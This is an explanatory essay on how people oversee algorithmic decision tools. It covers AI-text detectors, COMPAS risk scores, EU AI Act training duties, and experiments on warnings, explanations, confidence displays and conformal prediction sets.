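Universities face a similar problem with software that estimates whether a chatbot wrote a student's essay. The best-known product is from Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already had. It reports the percentage of the essay's text that it attributes to AI. A score of 40% means that the software classed about two-fifths of the text as AI-written, not that there is a 40% chance the essay was machine-written. The figure also doesn't show how likely that classification is to be wrong. Some rival detectors do present their percentage as a probability for the whole text.

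Turnitin has said that it wrongly flags fewer than 1% of human-written documents, counting a document as flagged only if the tool attributes more than a fifth of its text to AI. It also tells universities not to use the score as the sole basis for action against a student. When Vanderbilt University switched the tool off in 2023, it noted that it had submitted 75,000 papers the previous year, and that wrongly flagging 1% of them would have meant 750 false flags. The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many students cheated, and in a class where nobody did, every flag would be wrong.

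Treating a detector's output as proof is especially risky for people writing in a second language. *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for foreign students, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were nearly always right about the American essays, but on average they wrongly labelled 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated. All seven mislabelled the same 18 TOEFL essays.

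The false positives have to do with perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict each next word. Perplexity tends to be low in chatbot prose, because chatbots generate likely words, and in the prose of people with a limited English vocabulary. To test this explanation, the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the word choice in the TOEFL essays, and the false positive rate fell to about 12%. Essays edited by a chatbot were thus much less likely to be flagged than essays the students had written alone.

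People still cite that 61% in arguments about detectors, but it is a poor guide to the better current ones. The sample was small, the detectors dated from early 2023, and Turnitin's was not among them. Turnitin's own test that year found false positive rates of 1.4% for English learners and 1.3% for native writers on texts of at least 300 words. That result deserves some suspicion because the company was testing its own product, but independent results have improved as well. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one. The commercial detectors did better, and one of them, Pangram, had error rates close to zero, even on short passages. The study did not compare native with non-native writers, so it doesn't show whether the gap between them has closed. A lecturer who pastes an essay into a free website may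 also be using a detector much closer to the 2023 ones.

### Six thousand referrals

The Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) reported in October 2025 that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university accused some students based on little more than Turnitin's report. It asked students for their notes and internet search histories. A nursing student told the ABC that it took six months to clear her name. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes is why she missed out on a graduate job.

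The university's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called the figures substantially overstated, but confirmed that about a quarter of all referrals ended in dismissal. She said the university dismissed any case in which Turnitin's report was the only evidence. A dismissal does not prove that the student wrote the essay, so the dismissal rate is not the software's false positive rate. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025, and documents the ABC saw indicated that the university had known of problems for more than a year.

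In Florence, in Detroit and at the Australian university, the limitation was documented before anyone acted. Yet a detective could apply for a warrant, and a lecturer could open a misconduct case, without first recording any evidence besides the software's output. The accused person later had to do much of the checking. Osorio had to show that he wasn't at the bank, and students had to produce their drafts. The university's rule about cases with no other evidence was good, but it protected students only once somebody had applied it, and by then a student could have spent months with a missing grade. Proving that you wrote an essay is also harder than proving that you were 300 miles away, because a student who wrote straight into a document and kept no drafts may have nothing to show.

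## Telling deciders about limitations: warnings, documents and training

The Detroit police who arrested Robert Williams had a written warning, in capital letters, that a face match was not probable cause. Courts and legislators still rely heavily on this kind of remedy, which is inexpensive, and hardly anyone objects to giving people more information. But a warning helps only if its reader can tell from it what to do differently.

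### Five warnings for Wisconsin judges

After *State v. Loomis* (2016), judges in Wisconsin could go on using COMPAS at sentencing, but any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score had to carry five cautions:

- The company treats its method as a trade secret, so outsiders cannot see how the software weighs each fact.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk person.
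- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately class minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet tested it on a Wisconsin population.
- Its designers meant it for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge would struggle to act on any of these. Suppose she is sentencing a Black defendant with a score of 8. The third caution gives her a reason to doubt the score, but she can't tell from it whether the doubt is justified or how large the error might be. She could treat the 8 as a 7, a 5 or an 8. An unsigned *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case (2017) predicted that the warnings would not make judges much more sceptical, partly because they didn't indicate how strong the criticisms were.

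Lansing found that New York's version of COMPAS overestimated the risk for older people and certain traffic offenders. A warning based on this finding would be much more useful, because a judge would know which way to adjust the score, and the published rearrest rates would give her some idea how far.

In the court's defence, it had little information of this sort to pass on. The news organisation ProPublica had published the best-known analysis of racial differences in COMPAS scores less than two months before the ruling. A more precise warning about race could also have led judges to mark down the scores of Black defendants alone. That would be using race to set a sentence, which American courts do not allow. If the scores are too high for one group, the remedy has to come from the company, or from the officials who chose to use the scores at sentencing.

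### Duties to inform and train

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, divides the job of informing deciders between a system's makers and the organisations that use it. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, welfare, policing and the courts.

According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 13*, makers must supply clear instructions that state what the system can do and where its performance is limited. The Commission's *Article 14* requires them to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias and override it. The Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the system to follow the instructions and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

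None of these three duties applies yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026. Lawmakers had originally set August 2026 for the first group but postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management.

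A broader duty has applied since February 2025, but lawmakers have already weakened it. Under the original Article 4, every maker and user of AI had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about it. Since late July 2026, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they need only take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge in any individual. The stated reason is that the old duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small firms most.

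That concession is reasonable for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its newsletter. It matters more for a bank, although the bank will face the stricter training duty in Article 26 from December 2027. These articles require a maker to enable overseers to interpret the output and an employer to appoint trained people, but even then neither has to test whether those people read a score correctly. A 2025 legal analysis by Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, which shares the title *Better Together?* with the child-protection experiment, concludes that the Act only partly turns its aim of fairer decisions into working rules. They blame, among other things, the way the Act splits oversight between makers and users, and its lack of provisions on how organisations should arrange oversight.

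In September 2025, California approved regulations from its privacy agency on automated decisions. From January 2027, businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about people, such as whether to offer a job or a loan, must give those people notices and other rights. These duties don't apply if a human is involved in the decision, but a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

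A company whose recruiters cannot interpret a score would therefore have to treat the decision as automated. This gives the company a financial reason to train them, but also a reason to exaggerate how much they understand. The definition includes no test of their knowledge, so its value will depend on how closely the agency checks.

Documents may also fail to reach the person who needs them. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed a short, standard document that states what a model is for, how it performs for different groups and where it should not be used. Such a document usually goes to the people who choose and install the software, so a caseworker may see only the score.

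The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) describes a tool that authorities in the Basque Country have used since 2010 to estimate the likelihood of severe violence by a partner. Its designers built it for the police, and judges began using it later. Judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its output, were unsure how to use the scores and sometimes followed them uncritically. The judges' use of the tool also resembles the problem in the fifth Loomis caution, since it was built for a different official's decisions.

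### Less trust or better judgement

An experiment may find that a warning makes people follow a tool less often. That alone does not prove the warning helped. Suppose a tool gives the right yes-or-no recommendation in a share a of cases. People follow a share R of its correct recommendations and a share W of its wrong ones. Then:

share of correct decisions = a × R + (1 − a) × (1 − W)

The table applies this to a tool that is right 80% of the time.

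| | Correct recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 90% | 70% | 78% |
| After a warning that lowers trust in everything | 80% | 60% | 72% |
| After training that helps people spot mistakes | 90% | 50% | 82% |

The general warning does harm because most of the additional recommendations it leads people to reject are correct. If a warning equally lowers the rates at which people follow correct and incorrect recommendations, it increases the number of correct decisions only when the tool is wrong more than half the time. Even for a group where the tool is right 60% of the time, lowering both rates by 10 points would make decisions 2 points less accurate. Hearing that a tool is "less accurate for minorities" is therefore a poor reason to override it at random for them.

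The formula counts all mistakes equally, but a court may consider some worse than others. A warning that made judges doubt only the "high risk" labels would keep some harmless people out of jail, and a court might accept more mistakes overall in exchange. Most experiments, however, measure whether people followed the tool, and some do not separate its good advice from its bad advice.

### Professionals who knew the system discriminated

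The European Commission's research centre tested what professionals do when they know that a system may lead them to discriminate. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. In the hiring version, applicants had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. In the lending version, each applicant received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

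The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would perform best. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The generic models were somewhat more accurate, at 91% to 92% compared with about 85%, although the researchers had no separate test data to confirm these figures. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

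Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose between applicants in 12 pairs. They earned more if an applicant they chose had performed well. Of these, 460 worked alone, 474 had the fair system and 477 had the generic one. Those with a system could see how much weight it gave each characteristic and how it graded each applicant.

The researchers told the generic group that the system used nationality and gender, and that relying on it might therefore lead them to discriminate. They told the other group that relying on the fair system would ensure they did not discriminate on those grounds.

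Participants followed the two systems about equally, and neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either system, but participants with a system earned no more than those without one.

Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Without AI, participants favoured women over men with similar characteristics, and Germans over Italians. The fair system eliminated the preference for women but did not reduce bias by nationality. Participants with the generic system favoured men instead and also discriminated against Italians. So professionals who knew that the generic system could lead them to discriminate still shifted their choices in the direction it favoured.

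Before the task, participants had said which kinds of applicant they favoured, and Germans and Italians each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. These preferences affected their choices about as strongly with either system as without one. This is mildly reassuring, because the researchers had worried that a biased person might use a fair system's grades as a baseline from which to discriminate more precisely.

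The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, but it cannot isolate the effect of the warning, because the generic system always came with a warning and the fair one always came with reassurance. Without the warning, people might have followed the generic system much more often, which would mean the warning worked to some extent, or they might have followed it just as often. To find out, researchers would need to give some people the generic system without a warning and some the fair system without reassurance.

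A warning also had little room to reduce people's reliance on the systems, because they followed them so little. The warning was about fairness, and nothing in it suggested that the generic system was bad at picking the best performers, which was what participants were trying to do. In interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, so someone who fully understands a warning may still ignore it if they think their employer would want them to.

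The interviewees asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. The Policy Lab suggests giving deciders data on their own performance and possible biases, which documents about the software can't provide.

### A chart of the model's bias

A more detailed warning might work better than a sentence or two at the start. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, displayed a chart of the model's ethnic bias beside each recommendation. The chart showed how large the bias was, which group it hurt and which facts contributed to it, and a short video explained how to read the chart.

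Forty-eight Americans without special expertise, half of them Black and half white, decided whether to grant parole. The researchers adapted the cases from COMPAS data and copied each criminal record across race and sex, so the groups had identical records and reoffending rates. Everyone made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart.

The researchers simulated the recommendations, which were right half the time, and filled the charts with randomly generated figures. This kept the conditions balanced, but it also meant that the charts could not help anyone decide a particular case.

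With the chart, the gaps in how participants treated different groups were significantly smaller on most measures than when they worked alone. The improvement over the AI without a chart was marginal. Among the people participants refused parole, the share who had gone on to reoffend also rose, from 45% when participants worked alone to 53% with the AI alone and 63% with the AI and chart.

Other results did not improve. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions. Participants agreed with the AI 59% of the time without the chart and 57% with it, not a significant difference. They also found the system harder to use with the chart, rating it 65 out of 100, compared with 73 for the AI alone and 76 for no AI. When the researchers checked their understanding, participants identified the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time.

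The fairness result has a serious weakness. Each person made only 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. The researchers measured each person's gap between groups, ignoring its direction. With so few decisions, large gaps arise by luck. A participant who judged four white and four Black candidates and made one more mistake about one group than about the other had a gap of 25 percentage points.

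The last column of the table shows the average gap for someone who has a 60% chance of being right about each candidate, whatever the candidate's race or sex.

| | Decisions per person | Accuracy gap by race | Accuracy gap by sex | Gap expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 24.5 points | About 27 points |
| With AI | 16 | 16.7 points | 17.2 points | About 19 points |
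| With AI and chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 11.0 points | About 14 points |

Daish and colleagues foresaw the problem and report that in a simulation before the study, the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect. But in all three conditions, the gaps they measured are no larger than chance would produce. People who were impartial in every condition would have shown much the same pattern, so these figures are not good evidence that the chart made anyone fairer.

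The result for parole refusals may have a similar cause. When participants worked alone, their individual rates of correct refusals averaged 45%, yet their overall accuracy averaged 60%. Half the candidates had reoffended, so a person whose refusals were right less than half the time would do worse than a coin toss overall. People who refused parole to very few candidates may have pulled down the average for refusals, and that is most likely when they have only eight decisions to make. Repeating the experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would settle both questions fairly cheaply.

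### Explanations that people can check

Explaining a single recommendation might help people spot mistakes, but it can also make a mistake more convincing. The European Union's *TechDispatch* describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. When an incorrect recommendation came with a limited but easily readable explanation, the clinicians chose significantly worse treatments.

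Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles and told them that the AI assisting them had been right about 76% of the time. Participants got 37% of the puzzles right on their own and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, their accuracy barely changed, at 49%, but they became more confident. Although they knew the AI's overall record, they followed it less often than that record would have justified.

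Explanations were much more useful for logic questions from the American law school admission test. In this experiment, 80 people each answered ten questions, and the AI was right about six of the ten.

| | Correct AI answers followed | AI mistakes corrected | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
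| With a chatbot's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The chatbot's explanations led people to accept more of the AI's correct answers and reject more of its wrong ones, and they became more accurate than the AI itself. They still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. Each group had only 20 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The difference between the two tasks probably has to do with checking. A reader can compare each step of a verbal argument with the wording of the question and find the faulty one. Nobody can check a forecast of rearrest that way, because the answer lies in the future. An explanation that a man scored 8 because of his age and past convictions may be perfectly accurate, and it still leaves the judge with no means of telling whether he will be arrested again. I would therefore expect

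 the logic results to carry over poorly to bail or child welfare.

### What learners do in training

Unlike a warning, training gives people time to practise. The European Union's *TechDispatch* recommends teaching them how the system works, what they are supposed to achieve and how to override the output, and showing them examples of the system's failures. It adds that people need criteria for a good decision when there is no clear right answer. Most of this advice is sensible, but some parts have stronger evidence than others.

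General lessons about machine learning seem to have the least effect. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, Chiang and Yin (2022) compared read-only tutorials with interactive ones, and lessons about machine learning in general with lessons about the model people were going to use. An interactive tutorial about the specific model helped people who were already good at the task rely on the model less where they could outperform it. None of the tutorials changed how much people who were bad at the task relied on the model.

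This fits how selective reliance works, since a person can improve on a wrong recommendation only if they have another way of reaching the right answer. It is also a reason not to treat a general course on AI as preparation for using a particular tool, though such a course might satisfy Article 4.

Industrial control rooms have a longer history of training people on a system's failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with software that diagnosed faults. All of them knew the software could be wrong, but only half saw it make mistakes during training. That half checked more of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, but still did not check them all.

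That comparison comes close to the test of warnings that the Commission's experiment lacked, and it found that experiencing failures worked better than being told about them. However, the sample was tiny, and plant operators can check a diagnosis against the gauges, so the result may not apply to deciders who have no such check. Seeing failures might also make people distrust the whole system, so trainers need to show them both where it fails and where it works.

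Mozannar and colleagues (2023) automated this step in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their software searches past cases for clusters where people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each cluster by contrasting the cases inside it with similar ones outside. During training, people practise on examples from each cluster, get feedback and learn the matching rule. In a test of spotting traffic lights in street photos, people who had this training were about five percentage points more accurate.

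A court or probation service could use the same idea. Lansing's finding about older people and traffic offenders already describes two weak regions, and a trainer could build lessons around it. But the method requires the right answer for each past case. Bail data have a selective labels problem, because courts can observe whether a defendant would reoffend or miss court only if the defendant is released. The training could therefore teach judges where the tool fails among released defendants, but not among those who were detained.

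This problem is deeper for child-welfare workers, because the tool predicts something other than what they have to decide. In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami and colleagues (2023) therefore judged training by how people used the tool, not by whether they matched a correct answer. Novices who practised screening reports of possible maltreatment with an AI's predictions came to disagree with the AI in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. Their explanations showed that they had used the written account of each case, which the model could not see.

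This kind of training is closest to what a real screener needs, because a caller's story may contain a fact that makes a prediction irrelevant. But its value depends on whether experienced workers are good examples to copy. If they share a prejudice about certain families, novices could learn it too, so the training would need a separate check on how families of different races fared.

Few of these experiments could have found an effect on fairness between groups. Some tasks involved objects, such as traffic lights and faulty valves, and Cohen and colleagues report no outcomes by group for their puzzles. People who became more selective about which outputs to rely on would treat groups more equally if they caught the mistakes that fell mainly on one group. But average accuracy would also rise if they only got better at catching mistakes about people like themselves.

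To check this, an employer would have to record which groups applicants belonged to, and European law restricts the use of data such as ethnic origin. Under the European Union's 2026 regulation, organisations that use high-risk systems may now process such data to detect and correct bias, where this is strictly necessary and with safeguards, but they are not required to check for bias.

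## Showing deciders how uncertain a prediction is

A lender who has learned that a tool is often wrong still has to guess which of its predictions to doubt. Software can help by showing how uncertain each prediction is, using a confidence figure, an interval, a warning flag or a list of possible answers. Some systems withhold doubtful predictions altogether. A display can't show uncertainty that nobody has measured, such as uncertainty about what jailed people would have done if released. It can still be useful if it leads people to reject more wrong predictions without rejecting as many right ones.

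### Confidence figures and intervals

A confidence figure is the probability that a model assigns to its answer being correct. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but this did not improve their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) attributed this to people having difficulty with the same cases as the model.

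Suppose a model gives 60 of 100 answers with high confidence and gets 54 of them right, and gives the other 40 with low confidence and gets 24 right. Someone who follows every answer gets 78 right. Someone who follows only the confident answers and decides the other 40 cases alone gets 84 right if they judge three-quarters of those cases correctly, but only 74 if they judge half correctly. Using the model's confidence this way is sensible in both cases, but it improves the results only if the person is more accurate than the model on the low-confidence cases.

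Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a decision-maker who knows nothing the model doesn't can do no better than act on a well-calibrated probability. But if a doctor, for example, has learned something else from a patient, the probability may be wrong for that patient because it reflects only the facts the model had.

People don't always pay much attention to confidence figures. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with an AI, and the confidence it displayed did not strongly predict whether they switched answers. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question had more effect, raising appropriate switching by 12%. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when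 the AI's certainty was high and about 5.6 when it was low. Explaining the uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that people learned through repeated experience to correct for an AI's badly calibrated confidence, so practice may help. But judges get little such practice, because a released defendant may not miss a court date until months later, and a judge cannot learn whether a jailed defendant would have missed one.

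An interval, unlike a confidence figure, shows how much evidence supports a probability. Suppose 20% of past borrowers defaulted in each of two groups, but the 95% interval runs from about 18% to 23% for a group of 1,000 and from 11% to 33% for a group of 50. A lender could respond to the wider interval by asking for more documents. But a lender who refuses anyone whose interval reaches above 25% would lend to the first group and refuse the second, even though both groups defaulted at the same rate. Such a rule would refuse minorities more often, because lenders usually have fewer records for them.

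Intervals are popular, but the evidence on whether they help is unsettled. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2021 review by Umang Bhatt and colleagues for the claim that people decide better with an estimate and an interval than with an estimate alone. Sargeant and colleagues, who include Bhatt, cite what appears to be the same review for the claim that people struggle to interpret uncertainty. Hullman and her co-authors write that even researchers misread 95% intervals. Even when read correctly, a borrower's interval only shows how precisely the lender knows the group's default rate, which doesn't help the lender spot which borrowers the model has got wrong.

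### Entropy and warning flags

To flag doubtful predictions automatically, an agency needs a measure of doubt and a threshold. The usual measure is entropy. For a yes-or-no prediction, where p is the predicted probability of "yes", it is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when p is 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 50%. It is 0.47 at 10% and 0.88 at 30%. An agency that flags every prediction with an entropy of at least 0.9 will flag probabilities between about 32% and 68%.

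The formula uses only p, so anyone who can already see p learns nothing new from the flag. The flag could also mislead. With Pierce County's arrest rates, entropy is 0.70, 0.81 and 0.86 for scores of 1, 2 and 3, and 0.94, 0.96 and 0.99 for scores of 4, 5 and 6. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore flag everyone who scored 4 or more and nobody else. A judge might take the flag as further evidence of danger, although it only means that these people's arrest rates are closer to 50%.

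More seriously, entropy is calculated only from the model's predicted probability, which may be wrong. If a model gives a borrower a 5% chance of default when the true chance is 50%, the entropy is 0.29 and no flag appears.

Poelitz and colleagues observed this kind of failure in a puzzle game, in which a person described a piece and an AI had to pick it out of 24. When the researchers filled the board with lookalike pieces, the AI's error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but its entropy hardly changed. The model often moved most of its probability to a single wrong piece instead of spreading it over the lookalikes. The three language models they tested asked for clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions.

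They then showed 210 people recorded moves and asked whether they would accept each one. Everyone judged the same moves, but the AI's messages differed between groups. Some people saw only its original message, which often just repeated the instruction. Others also saw a precise description of the piece it had picked, and for some of them the messages also expressed doubt about certain moves. In one version, the researchers added doubt to about half of the moves they knew were wrong and to no others. In another, they added it wherever the model's entropy was high. A final group saw the original message and the board.

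| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| Description | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Description, doubt on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Description, doubt where entropy was high | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

In the last column, a good decision means accepting a right move or not accepting a wrong one, given that the AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

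People can use a warning that appears in the right places. But the researchers could place it there only because they knew which moves were wrong, and no court has that kind of knowledge about its predictions. The entropy warnings fell on 42 moves, of which 29 (69%) were wrong, hardly better than the 64% expected from placing warnings at random. When one of these warnings fell on a right move, people accepted the move 49% of the time, compared with 87% for the same moves without a warning. They also accepted slightly more of the wrong moves that carried no warning, 62% compared with 56%. That difference may be chance, but it would make sense if people took a missing warning as reassurance.

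Adding entropy warnings to the description did not significantly change how well people told right moves from wrong ones overall. If the AI had been more accurate, with 80% of its moves right, and people had still accepted right and wrong moves at the same rates, 71% of their decisions would have been good with the description alone, and 58% with the warnings added.

The plain description reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points and barely reduced acceptance of right ones. It worked because people could compare the piece with the instruction, which is harder to do with a forecast of rearrest.

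### Doubt inside a chatbot's answer

A chatbot's answer may contain a dozen claims, some much less reliable than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether it helps to show people which parts of an answer are uncertain, in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with a language model's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

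One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, and a third saw the answer with its less probable words shaded red. The fourth group saw no information about uncertainty.

| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 62% |
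| Score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading the words raised overall agreement with the model's answers from 67% to 73%, but agreement rose about as much for wrong answers as for right ones, so the gains and losses cancelled out. This may be because the shading shows how predictable each word was, and a model can make a false statement in entirely predictable words.

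The diagram led people to check less. The share who clicked a link on a given question fell from 56% to 32%, and the share who searched the web fell from 34% to 25%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for participants to judge the answer's reliability without outside sources. Their accuracy did not measurably fall, but they had replaced independent evidence with the model's assessment of itself. The single score did not affect how often people agreed with the model or checked its answers, but it made them less confident in their own answers.

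The three displays differed in appearance and in how the software calculated the uncertainty, so the level of detail may not be the only cause. The model's confidence scores were also probably too high, as such scores often are, and a better-calibrated model might have given people more useful information. Wording also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kim and others in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal mention of uncertainty did.

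### A list of possible answers

When a doctor sees "psoriasis, 60%", she may not think about melanoma. A list that includes both would remind her. A method called conformal prediction produces such lists, known as prediction sets, and guarantees how often they contain the right answer. The common version has four steps:

1. Choose an error rate. With a rate of 10%, the list should contain the right answer at least 90% of the time.
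2. Score held-out cases. Take, say, 99 cases with known answers that the developers did not use to train the model. Give each a score of one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means the model did badly.
3. Take the cut-off. For n held-out cases and an error rate of α, sort the scores from low to high and count up to position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 90th score. Say it is 0.85.
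4. Return every answer that passes. In a new case, the list includes each answer whose score is 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives 50% to eczema, 30% to psoriasis, 16% to melanoma and 4% to ringworm, the doctor sees the first three. If it gives 92% to eczema, she sees only eczema. A longer list therefore means the prediction is more uncertain.

The guarantee works because the new case, if it comes from the same population as the 99 old ones, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when they are ranked together. It has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90 places. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model produces longer lists.

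The 90% is an average over many cases, and Hullman and colleagues warn that people mistake it for a guarantee about the list in front of them. A list also doesn't show which of its answers is most likely. One doctor may check whether her own diagnosis is on it, another may consider only the diagnoses it contains, and a third may plan for the worst one. A well-calibrated probability gives clearer guidance.

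The guarantee holds for any number of held-out cases, which can also mislead people. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may rely on too few. With nine cases, for example, the cut-off is the highest score. The lists would still contain the right answer 90% of the time on average across many hospitals using the method, but in one hospital out of 20 they would do so less than 72% of the time.

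Lists are least useful for yes-or-no predictions, which are the kind that courts and lenders mostly use. In Pierce County, at least 19% of people at every score had a new arrest, and at least 55% did not. Predicting a single answer from the score would therefore be wrong at least 19% of the time. To guarantee that at least 90% of its lists included the actual outcome, a tool that used only the score would have to give at least 47% of people the list "arrest or no arrest", which rules out neither outcome.

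### Equal guarantees that help people unequally

Lists guaranteed to contain the right answer 90% of the time overall may contain it 95% of the time for one group and 80% for another. Researchers call this percentage "coverage", and many assumed that equal coverage for each group would be fair. Developers can equalize coverage by repeating the steps above separately for each group, so that each has its own cut-off.

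*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024, updated 2025) tested that assumption on 600 people. Earlier work, including *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), had found that lists made people more accurate overall, and the new experiment examined who benefited.

Two hundred participants guessed which of 20 occupations people had from photos shown for one second. Another 200 read short biographies and chose among ten occupations, and the rest listened to actors and chose among eight emotions. Within each task, a quarter of the participants worked without help. The others saw lists with 90% coverage on average, lists with 90% coverage in each group, or lists from a simpler method that aims for a chosen average length. Everyone judged 50 cases after 20 practice cases and learned the right answer each time.

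The table gives the odds of a correct answer with a list, divided by the odds without one. For someone who gets half the cases right without a list, 1.37 means getting about 58% right with one, and 0.91 means about 48%.

| Task | Group in the photo, text or recording | 90% on average | 90% in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | Younger | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photos | Middle-aged | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Photos | Older | 1.08 | 0.91 |
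| Photos | Age unknown | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Biographies | Women | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies | Men | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Recordings | Women | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Recordings | Men | 1.36 | 1.12 |

Equal coverage widened the gap between the most-helped and least-helped groups in all three tasks. The percentage by which the most-helped group's figure exceeded the least-helped group's grew from 26% to 51% for photos, from 12% to 33% for biographies, and from 1% to 28% for recordings. Several individual figures, including the apparent harm to older people, are not statistically significant, so the consistent pattern across tasks is stronger evidence than any single figure.

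Cresswell and colleagues attribute the result to the length of the lists. If the model is worse at recognising older people's occupations, their lists contain the right answer less often. Those lists need more answers to reach equal coverage, while younger people's lists can lose some. In the photo task, equalising coverage increased the largest difference in average length between groups from 0.75 answers to 3.16. Participants gain little from a list of seven answers that includes the right one, compared with seeing the right answer alone. The researchers therefore recommend giving all groups lists of the same average length, or giving them one-answer lists equally often.

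List length seems to matter, but it doesn't explain one of the paper's results. In the biography task, the simpler method gave men and women lists that differed in length by only 0.01 answers. Yet the lists helped much more with women's biographies than with men's, and the gap was 34%, about the same as with equal coverage.

Who reads the list also matters. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulated two extremes, an expert who always recognises the right answer if it is on the list and a guesser who picks from the list at random. Suppose one method gives lists of five answers with 95% coverage, and another gives lists of two with 85%. The expert would be right 95% of the time with the long lists and 85% with the short ones, while the guesser would be right 19% and 42.5% of the time. Cresswell's participants had one second to look at a photo, so they were probably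 closer to guessing than a dermatologist would be. For real experts, equal coverage could be the fairer choice.

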